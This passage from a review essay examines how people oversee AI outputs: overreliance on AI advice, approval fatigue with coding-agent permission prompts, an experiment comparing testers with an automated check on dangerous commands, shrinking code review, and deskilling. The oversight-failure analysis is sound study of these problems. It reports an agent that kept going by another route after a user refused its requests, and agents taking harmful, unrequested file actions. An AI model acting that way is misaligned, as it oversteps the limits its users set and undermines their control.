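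But participants didn't get better at catching errors. Averaged over the two kinds of display, they followed right advice in 69.9% of cases without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, following its advice more often, whether right or wrong, would still raise accuracy. Following more of the right advice adds about 3.5 percentage points to overall accuracy (75% of 4.7), and overriding less of the wrong advice takes away about 0.6 (25% of 2.3).

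The signal detection measures introduced at the start support the same conclusion. From the simplest display to the fullest, sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 0.31 to 0.38, while the criterion (c) rose from 0.31 to 0.56. The participants mainly became more willing to accept the AI's proposals. With either display, about 22% of the advice they followed was wrong. Because they followed more advice with the fullest display, they followed wrong advice in 16.1 of every 100 decisions, up from 14.1 with the simplest.

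Someone who always followed the AI would have been right in 75% of cases, well above the accuracy of any of the four groups, which is a good reason not to equate accuracy with appropriate reliance. The experiment didn't collect participants' answers before they saw the AI's advice, so it can't show how many changed their minds because of it.

Showing people the separate assessments had a more worrying effect. When the two assessments agreed, showing them led people to follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but to override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%), evidently because they treated agreement as confirmation. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference, so people evidently did not treat disagreement as a warning.

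In this experiment, agreement didn't indicate whether the AI was right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the advertisements so that it was right 75% of the time with or without agreement. Agreement might be a useful sign in a real system. But all the assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice, so a reviewer shouldn't count them as two independent opinions. The results for wrong advice also come from only 16 advertisements, eight with agreement and eight without, and some of these may have been unusually difficult.

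### Medical advice and expertise

Expertise may only partly protect people from wrong advice. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often. But in the mammogram experiment that EDPS cites, wrong suggestions reduced even experienced radiologists' accuracy.

Mishra and colleagues cite two studies of medical images in which people with less expertise gained the most. In one, physicians who didn't specialize in reading X-rays benefited from correct advice that came with an explanation. In the other, more detailed AI outputs were most useful to less experienced participants. These findings are encouraging for hospitals with few radiologists, but a benefit from correct advice doesn't show what happens when the advice is wrong. A physician who needs help reading an X-ray may be less able than a radiologist to notice an error in the AI's advice.

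Another study they cite found that clinicians accept an AI system's findings on an image more readily than its overall conclusion. The clinicians preferred evidence they could weigh over advice alone. A clinician may be able to check a marked region by looking at the scan, but checking the conclusion that a patient needs urgent treatment also requires the patient's history.

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used laypeople or online workers, a limitation that researchers acknowledged in about half of the experiments. Seven experiments used simulated AI advice. The results for used cars and beer reviews therefore tell us more about how people generally treat advice than about how often a particular hospital will miss an error.

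### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

An AI's answer can be supported with the documents it was based on, as well as with a written explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people such documents. Each person assessed eight claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. For every claim, the screen showed the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two boxes that opened the documents. Participants had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

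One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI rated this false, with 31% certainty. A third of the participants saw only this verdict and the certainty. Another third read an explanation of the verdict, which pointed out that the claim distorted a quotation. According to the original, a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The final third read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, produced with the method that Sun and colleagues developed.

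| | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The participants were much better at telling whether the AI was right than those in the used-car experiment, but the explanations contributed little to this. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, and their sensitivity was almost the same (d′ of about 0.98, 0.98 and 1.03). The experiment was large enough to detect a medium effect, but it could have missed a difference of a few points. For example, people who read an explanation of the verdict used wrong verdicts slightly more often.

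People did read less when they had an explanation. Just over half of them opened every document, compared with 83% of participants without one. They apparently used the explanation as a summary, and their judgement was not measurably worse. Some also used it to look for mistakes. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let people evaluate the AI's output successfully. This is plausible, and participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. But all three groups had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. The claims may also have been easier to judge than car prices.

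Choosing more research also does less harm than rejecting a correct medical warning. Participants could choose it whenever they were unsure, and if the verdict was right, they lost only time. Caution was therefore easier than in the used-car experiment, where anyone who overrode correct advice gave a wrong answer.

The documents didn't name their sources, so some participants judged them by their style and whether they contained statistics. One participant said that numbers from respectable sources were usually persuasive, although they couldn't know whether these sources were respectable. A false document with plenty of figures might have misled them.

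The study's results on trust are hard to interpret. Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more followed it more often (a correlation of 0.43), but Warren and colleagues report negative correlations within each of the three groups. The groups had similar levels of trust and used the verdicts about equally often, so these correlations are unlikely to all be correct.

### The cost of checking

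The simplest account of why explanations often fail is that people don't find them worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes overreliance as partly a strategic choice, in which a person weighs the effort of doing the task or working through the explanation against the benefit of getting the answer right.

Their experiments support this. When the task was harder, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. People used explanations less and accepted more wrong answers when the explanations were harder to understand. A bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance. People were also willing to give up some pay for an AI's help with a harder task or for an AI with clearer explanations.

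A simple rule expresses the idea. Checking is worthwhile if

chance that the advice is wrong × value of catching the error > effort of checking

Suppose the advice is wrong 10% of the time, checking always reveals an error, and catching an error is worth five minutes of effort to the person. A person who follows the rule will then check the advice only if checking takes at most 30 seconds.

| Task | Time to do it alone | Time to check with the explanation | What the person does |
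|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | Checks, with or without the explanation |
| Hard, with a clear explanation | 3 minutes | 20 seconds | Checks by using the explanation |
| Hard, with an obscure explanation | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Accepts the advice unchecked |

The explanation changes the result only in the second case. If a bonus doubles the value of catching an error, it is worth spending up to a minute on checking an answer. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, it is worth spending up to six seconds, so people have less reason to check any single answer when the AI is more accurate.

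This account fits the beer reviews. Participants took around 17 seconds to answer each one, so a highlighted phrase could save them little effort. It also fits how often people open evidence. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, people followed links to evidence on other websites between about 7% and 28% of the time. In their own experiment, where one click opened the text on the same page, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Convenience may not be the only reason, since the explanations referred to the documents and fact-checking may have seemed a more serious task.

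The used-car experiment fits less well. The explanations were short, participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on every advertisement, and the task was clearly difficult for them. Easy-to-read explanations should have reduced overreliance under these conditions, but they didn't. Perhaps an explanation can be easy to read without making the answer easier to check.

### Whether the answer can be verified

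*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. An account of how the AI reasoned doesn't necessarily do that. Suppose an AI states that 391 is not prime. Finding its factors by hand takes a while, but anyone can check the explanation that 17 × 23 = 391 in a few seconds. An explanation that 391 "resembles other numbers with factors" might faithfully describe the AI's method, but it wouldn't help anyone verify the answer.

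Fok and Weld think most decisions are more like the second case, because the task doesn't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For example, a buyer can confirm that a used car has low mileage for its age, but this doesn't establish that €14,000 is a reasonable price. Mishra and colleagues give the same reason for their own results. The explanations in their study described how the AI had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car.

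Even when an argument for option B on an LSAT question is sensible, the reader can't verify that B is the best answer without considering the other options. Comments on assertions had the same weakness, because an accurate description of what an assertion checks doesn't establish that it checks the right thing. The documents about windmills come closer to allowing verification, because a reader who finds the original quotation can see that the claim distorts it.

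This account risks becoming circular. If researchers decide that an explanation allowed verification because people caught more errors with it, no result could contradict the account. They would have to establish verifiability beforehand, perhaps by measuring how long people take to find the right answer with the explanation when they know it may be false. None of the experiments above did this, so the account is a good interpretation of their results but has not yet been tested as a prediction.

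An explanation reduces overreliance if it lets the reader find out that the answer is wrong, and if this takes little enough effort that the reader actually does it. A 200-page report might contain everything needed to refute a claim, but hardly anyone would read it for one decision. Mishra and colleagues also cite a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong outputs. Such inconsistencies are easy to notice, but a fluent model may not produce any when it is wrong.

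Relying on an AI may be reasonable even when nobody can verify its answer. Fok and Weld distinguish between outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following it was a sensible policy. If a car buyer knew that the AI was right 75% of the time and that they were right less often on their own, always following it would be sensible, even though it would lead to a wrong answer in a quarter of cases. That reasoning doesn't justify the same policy for a reviewer whose job is to stop those wrong answers.

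### Answering before seeing the advice

Instead of improving the explanation, designers can require people to think about the case for themselves before they accept the AI's advice. A feature that does this is called a cognitive forcing function. In the version Warren and colleagues describe, people must predict the answer before they see the AI's. People who have already made a judgement may notice a conflict with the AI's answer that they would have overlooked if they had seen that answer first.

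Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with simpler designs that showed a recommendation and an explanation. But they also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A company that chose its review tool based on employees' preferences might therefore choose one that lets more errors through.

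The gains were greatest for people with a high Need for Cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy demanding thought. This limits the value of cognitive forcing as a safeguard, because people who dislike such effort may give a careless first answer and then follow the AI anyway. Buçinca and colleagues call for more research on how much cognitive forcing to use and when.

Another approach is to make people consider alternatives. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations that gave arguments for the AI's second choice as well as its first. They also tested an adaptive version that showed both arguments when the AI's confidence was low and only the first when it was high. With the adaptive version, people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because people can doubt the AI's answer without knowing the right one.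 People also had to catch the AI's high-confidence mistakes, for which the display gave no counterargument.

Evaluative AI, as Warren and colleagues describe it, presents evidence for and against each possible answer and lets the person decide, without making a recommendation. This removes advice that people might follow too readily, but leaves them with most of the work.

Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the interventions with a positive influence, but Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI reduced reliance whether the AI was right or wrong. If that is typical, second opinions would raise both the catch rate and the false rejection rate.

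If organisations asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, they could measure relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) in ordinary work, whenever they later learn the correct answer. The extra time this takes depends on the task. A programmer could write down the expected output for one awkward input before seeing a generated assertion, which might take a minute. A radiologist who must read the whole scan before seeing the AI's finding has already done most of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

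## How repetition and volume affect approval

In the experiments on assertions, used cars and disputed claims, between a quarter and a half of the AI's outputs were wrong, and no participant judged more than 16 of them. In everyday work, by contrast, a developer who supervises a coding agent, a program that writes code and runs commands on the developer's behalf, may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. The rarity of errors and the number of approvals both make it more likely that an error gets through.

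### Why rare errors pass

A reviewer can start missing more errors without getting any worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer simply wants to be right as often as possible. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, signal detection theory gives the best criterion as

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. The reviewer in the first example, who caught half of the wrong outputs and rejected a tenth of the right ones, had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.28. With that sensitivity, the formula gives these results:

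| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best criterion (c) | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 74% | 26% |
| 10% | 1.72 | 14% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 3.59 | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

When only one output in a hundred is wrong, most suspicions are unfounded, so a reviewer who treats all mistakes as equal will make the fewest by approving almost everything. A reviewer who kept in mind that a missed error may do far more damage than a needless rejection would be stricter. But a needless rejection causes trouble immediately, while the reviewer may never hear about a bad approval. People don't calculate how strict to be, but after hundreds of approvals with no visible consequences, they can start approving almost everything out of habit.

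Attention also fails, whatever criterion a person intends to apply. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed this problem in industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over if something went wrong. She cited vigilance studies from around 1950, which found that even keen observers can't effectively watch a display that hardly ever changes for more than about 30 minutes. She concluded that people can't monitor for unlikely faults, so automatic alarms must. But operators also stop checking automation that has worked well for a long time, so they may not notice when an alarm fails.

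Plant managers traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings. Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" takes even less thought, so a complete record of approvals is weak evidence that anyone read the requests.

The comparison with plant operators is limited because an operator can overlook a gauge, while a permission prompt stops the agent until the developer answers. The developer can still answer without taking in the prompt's content.

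### Permission prompts and plans

Some of the best data on habitual approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may take an action such as running a command. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work.

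A high approval rate proves little by itself. If 99% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, and a reviewer who approved 97% would be rejecting too many. The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that the same users don't accept everything the agent proposes. But a developer can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, so the difference between 3% and 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous commands people approved.

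Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with human review. In 80, the user had allowed actions to go ahead automatically, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide. The sample includes only cases that someone chose to report, so it can't show how often approval fails.

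Reading each prompt more carefully would not always help. A permission prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The prompt shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. A code comment has the same weakness when it accurately describes an assertion but doesn't help anyone judge whether the assertion is right.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that careful review of code doesn't necessarily mean careful review of commands. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users of agents both approve more and hear of more incidents.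 The 61% is self-reported, from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and it could include developers who skip close review only for requests to read files. Still, a team that judged its oversight by the quality of its code reviews would miss these approvals, and a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

Companies may also misread frequent approval as trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that it may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. People have less reason to read the next request if refusing seems to achieve little.

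### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out how many dangerous commands people let through, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what the study measured.

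The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that uses AI models to decide which of the agent's actions to allow, and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

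| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands, and adding the testers would have raised this only to 89.6% (943 commands). The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. If their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. An organisation that relies on a person to catch what the software misses should therefore measure the person's catch rate on those cases.

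Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This would fit with approval becoming a habit. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the research company decided when each tester would see it. If the timing wasn't random, the later group may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

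Anthropic paid for the study and benefits from its conclusion. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and it promotes the feature as a way to let agents work longer without interruption. The testers had less to lose than a developer with a real project, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were obviously dangerous, so they should have been easier to catch.

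Anthropic also reports no false rejection rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or had stopped looking. If the drop from 17% to 5% is genuine, it suggests that they had stopped looking, because people don't forget in one session what a dangerous command looks like.

The 89% also depends on the commands in the study. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and warned that the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently evaluated an earlier version of auto mode and found a far higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They regard these tasks as a different workload and do not see their result as contradicting Anthropic's figures.

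In addition to the experiment, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

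This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users weren't randomly assigned to either mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions, so the result could reverse if the safety system flagged auto-mode sessions more often. For example, if it flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million auto-mode sessions, there would be 63 harmful sessions per million with manual approval and 72 per million with auto mode.

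The gap is so large that the experiment's flaws probably don't explain all of it. When obviously dangerous commands appear among many routine ones, an automated check may well catch more of them than a person clicking through prompts. But Anthropic didn't compare auto mode with a rested engineer who reads three requests a day about a production database, so the results give no reason to remove that engineer.

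### More code for the same reviewers

Permission prompts take seconds to answer, but reviewing code takes much longer, and AI has increased the amount of code waiting for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

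Because the number of active developers grew too, the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues also separated substantive reviews, in which a person wrote a comment, from silent approvals. Applying their percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to the work:

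| | Of every 100 pull requests before | Of the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests in total than before. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved most of the additional code without it. A silent approval may still be careful, since good code may need no comment, but it leaves no evidence that the reviewer understood the change.

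The time available for each line probably fell by much more than half, because pull requests also grew, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61. For example, a reviewer who spent five hours a week on 20 pull requests of 35 lines would have had 15 minutes for each, or about 26 seconds a line. With 40 pull requests of 61 lines, the same five hours would allow seven and a half minutes for each, or about 7 seconds a line. Real reviewers may have worked longer hours or used AI to read faster, and the study did not record reading time.

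After the announcement, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others from the first human review to the end, adjusting for size, author and month. In the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a substantive review, the whole process took at least 63 hours before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall figures recovered more because fewer pull requests received a substantive review. A manager who looked only at average delivery times could conclude that reviewers had caught up when they had stopped reviewing much of the code.

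This did not obviously harm the company. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. These results are the best evidence against the view that every change needs a person's attention, and the AI reviewers may have caught much of what people had caught. But these measures mainly detect faults that somebody notices quickly. As the histories of SciPy, Qiskit and pandas suggested, a wrong test can survive for a long time because it never fails. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They studied one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and did not randomly assign developers to use AI.

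Other studies suggest that the company isn't unusual. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers' comments per thousand lines in open-source AI projects fell for all pull requests, including those with no detectable use of AI. Reviewers with too much to read may check everything less closely, including code that colleagues write themselves.

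*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 respondents, 82% of whom had used AI for reviewing. The results don't support the idea that AI eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with reviews. But the survey can't rule out that the tools help, because teams with the most to review may also be the most likely to adopt them.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

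Reviewers may gradually lose the knowledge they need. This would be more serious than inattention or a shortage of reviewers, since rest can restore attention and a company can hire more people. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer" and argue that this loss is already happening.

One argument begins with the design of AI agents, which produce plans, commands and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Users have to judge each step while pursuing their own goals, so they take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is right if it passes its tests. Meanwhile, the agent does work that would have given users practice in finding evidence, diagnosing faults and questioning answers. Over time, users therefore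 become less able to intervene and rely on the agent even more.

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that a plant operator who has spent years watching automatic controls may have become inexperienced at running the plant, yet has to take over when something unusual goes wrong and the job is hardest. She also worried that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Software teams may face the same problem if new programmers review code before they have learned to write it.

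Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, training will favour such summaries, which make it even easier to skip the check. This could happen without anyone intending it. However, their argument is based on incentives, and they don't report measurements of any agent changing in this way.

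The evidence of skill loss is mixed. The most direct evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps and 648 from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

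A fall of six points within a few months would matter greatly to patients, but AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI, so the later patients may have differed in ways that the adjustments for age and sex missed. The doctors may also have been busier, or less attentive without their usual aid, rather than less skilled. The study measured how well doctors found growths by themselves, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes.

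In the clearest experiment on learning among programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on average in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one, and they weren't significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant about concepts or requested explanations tended to score better than those who just had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with. The quiz came straight after a short task, so it shows that people with the assistant learned less about the new library but doesn't show that experienced programmers forget what they already know.

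Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with an LLM had reduced brain connectivity, but this is little evidence of whether they could review an essay. None of these studies followed reviewers for months and measured how their catch rate changed, so the claim that oversight itself destroys the ability to oversee is plausible but unproven. However, Wu and colleagues cite Claude Code records showing that experienced users allow automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may have adapted by moving from approving each step to watching for signs of trouble, which could be a sensible use of their attention.

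Mitchell and colleagues reply to such objections that agents act instead of just returning results as a search engine does, so people have much more to keep track of and less time to adapt. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, since reviewers need attention and knowledge to use them. The experiments on car prices and assertions support this doubt, although their participants hadn't been worn down by months of reviewing.

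Fatigue and skill loss need different remedies. For fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and grouping related actions so that a person reviews them together. For skill loss, they recommend regular work without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A software team could have its reviewers write some tests themselves, starting from the specification.

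Another proposal is to plant known errors among the agent's outputs and record whether the reviewer catches them. An organisation could then measure the catch rate, which it can't get from approval records. Planting errors should also make reviewers stricter, because errors become more common. In the earlier calculation, raising the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 10% raised the catch rate from 0.2% to 14%. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers about the planted errors might prevent that, but they might then treat a real error as another exercise. The planted errors would also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a reviewer who learns to spot an obvious command to delete everything may still approve an assertion that compares two values when it should compare their positions.

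## How human roles are divided in a semi-automated pipeline

Reviewers have limited attention and knowledge, so an organisation has to decide where in a pipeline to use them. Designers of automatic controls faced the same choice decades ago. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a system's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

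According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the degrees come from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. At level 1 the person works unaided. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option once the person approves, which makes the person what Baum and Laux call a gate. At level 6 the computer acts unless the person objects within a limited time, which makes the person what they call a switch. At level 7 the computer acts first and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person at all.

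A single automation level for a whole pipeline would hide which tasks the AI does. One team might use AI to collect bug reports and recent changes, while its engineers write the tests. Another might have engineers collect the material and AI choose the expected results and add the tests to the suite. Both teams could call their pipeline half automated, but in the second, an AI mistake goes straight into the test oracle.

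Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by how it affects people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. Their secondary criteria are the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its decisions. By this standard, a reliable test generator could still be a poor choice if the engineers who use it no longer know what their tests cover.

### From the test goal to the release decision

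Suppose a website logs people out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and its owner reduces the limit to 15. The four functions recur throughout the work on the tests, and a team might divide them as follows.

| Step | Main function | What AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what changed | Gathering | Collects the new code, the requirement and old defect reports | Confirms that the requirement is the current one |
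| Set the test goal | Analysing, choosing | Lists risks, such as sessions that never expire | Decides which risks matter |
| Choose the technique and inputs | Choosing | Proposes boundary values of 14 and 16 minutes | Looks for cases the technique misses, such as a user with two open tabs |
| Set the expected results | Choosing | Derives them from the requirement | Checks them, and decides what should happen at exactly 15 minutes |
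| Run the tests | Acting | Runs them and keeps the logs | Nothing |
| Interpret the results | Analysing | Groups the failures and lists skipped tests | Decides whether the code or the test is at fault |
| Release | Choosing, acting | Assembles the evidence, and deploys after approval | Makes the decision |

The team loses little by fully automating the running of tests, because it requires no judgement. Setting the expected results requires the most judgement, because the requirement may not cover every case.

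A mistake in the first step can make every later step look correct. If AI retrieves the old requirement of 30 minutes, it will propose tests at 29 and 31 minutes. The expected results will match the document on the reviewer's screen, so the reviewer will probably approve them. A team that automates information gathering therefore needs someone to check the sources, even if a person approves every test.

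Some steps need an automatic check more than a human reviewer. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, argues that having a person review every AI contribution is cautious but incomplete. For each unit of work, Tan records whether AI takes part, what its output must pass before anyone uses it, and what happens if the evidence is insufficient. Tan tried this on a structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, divided into 17 units. An AI system wrote the program that defines the spar's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses were also favourable, but there was too little evidence that a more finely divided model of the spar would give the same values. The workflow therefore escalated the affected criteria to an engineer instead of counting them as met. This was a single run of Tan's own workflow,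 and Tan doesn't claim that it proves the whole workflow dependable.

An automatic check tests only the condition someone wrote into it. If a requirement says that sessions must end after 15 minutes of inactivity, a check that every session ends 15 minutes after login could run perfectly and still test the wrong condition. Tan treats the translation of a requirement into a checkable condition as a separate source of error, and notes that approving the translation doesn't prove it correct.

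### Four roles

Once a team has divided the functions, the people in it have one or more of four roles.

| Role | What the person must see | Authority they need | Explanation that serves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author: writes the goal or expected result before AI generates the test | The requirement, and someone who knows what it means | To settle unclear requirements | Concrete cases that reveal gaps in their instructions |
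| Approver: the reviewer who decides on every item before it takes effect | The item, the requirement, and evidence from outside the generator | To reject an item without having to repair it | A test design argument, and a case in which the test ought to fail |
| Supervisor: decides only the cases that the pipeline escalates | The reason for the escalation, and what the system has already done | To stop the pipeline and undo its actions | The source of the uncertainty, and a log of events |
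| Auditor: checks a sample afterwards | A random sample that includes items nobody questioned | To withdraw bad items and suspend the generator | Patterns across many outputs |

Authors need their time at the start, before test generation. Settling a question such as "Is a session of exactly 15 minutes still valid?" takes a few minutes then, but settling it later may mean changing dozens of tests.

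An approver's work grows with the number of items. Participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment spent an average of about 105 seconds on each short assertion. At that rate, 100 assertions would take nearly three hours, and the approver's attention may well lapse before the end.

A supervisor handles far fewer cases but can catch only the errors that the system escalates:

overall catch rate = share of wrong outputs escalated × supervisor's catch rate on those outputs

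If the system escalates 60% of the wrong outputs and the supervisor catches 80% of those, the pipeline stops 48% of its errors. Better explanations for the supervisor can't raise that share above 60%. Supervisors also need free time at short notice, because someone with a full day of other work will deal with an escalation late or in a hurry.

An auditor's conclusions depend on the size of the sample. Tan cites a standard rule for samples without errors. If p is the true error rate, the chance that n independent cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

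(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An auditor who finds no errors in 300 tests can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the generator's tests are wrong. But this assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who catches only 49% of wrong assertions, as Kaufman and Murali's participants did, could conclude only that fewer than about 2% are wrong. The result also applies only to the generator that produced the sample, so the auditor has to repeat the audit after the supplier changes the model.

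In a small team, one person may have several roles, which is risky when the same misunderstanding can affect more than one of them. Authors who misread a requirement will probably approve tests that share their misreading, and auditors who sample their own approvals may repeat their mistakes. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) propose in *SDAD* that software teams separate generating code from the authority to release it, with a sign-off after each phase. They would let an independent AI agent give some of these approvals, which somebody would then have to audit. They don't report a trial of this proposal.

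### Autonomy levels for AI agents

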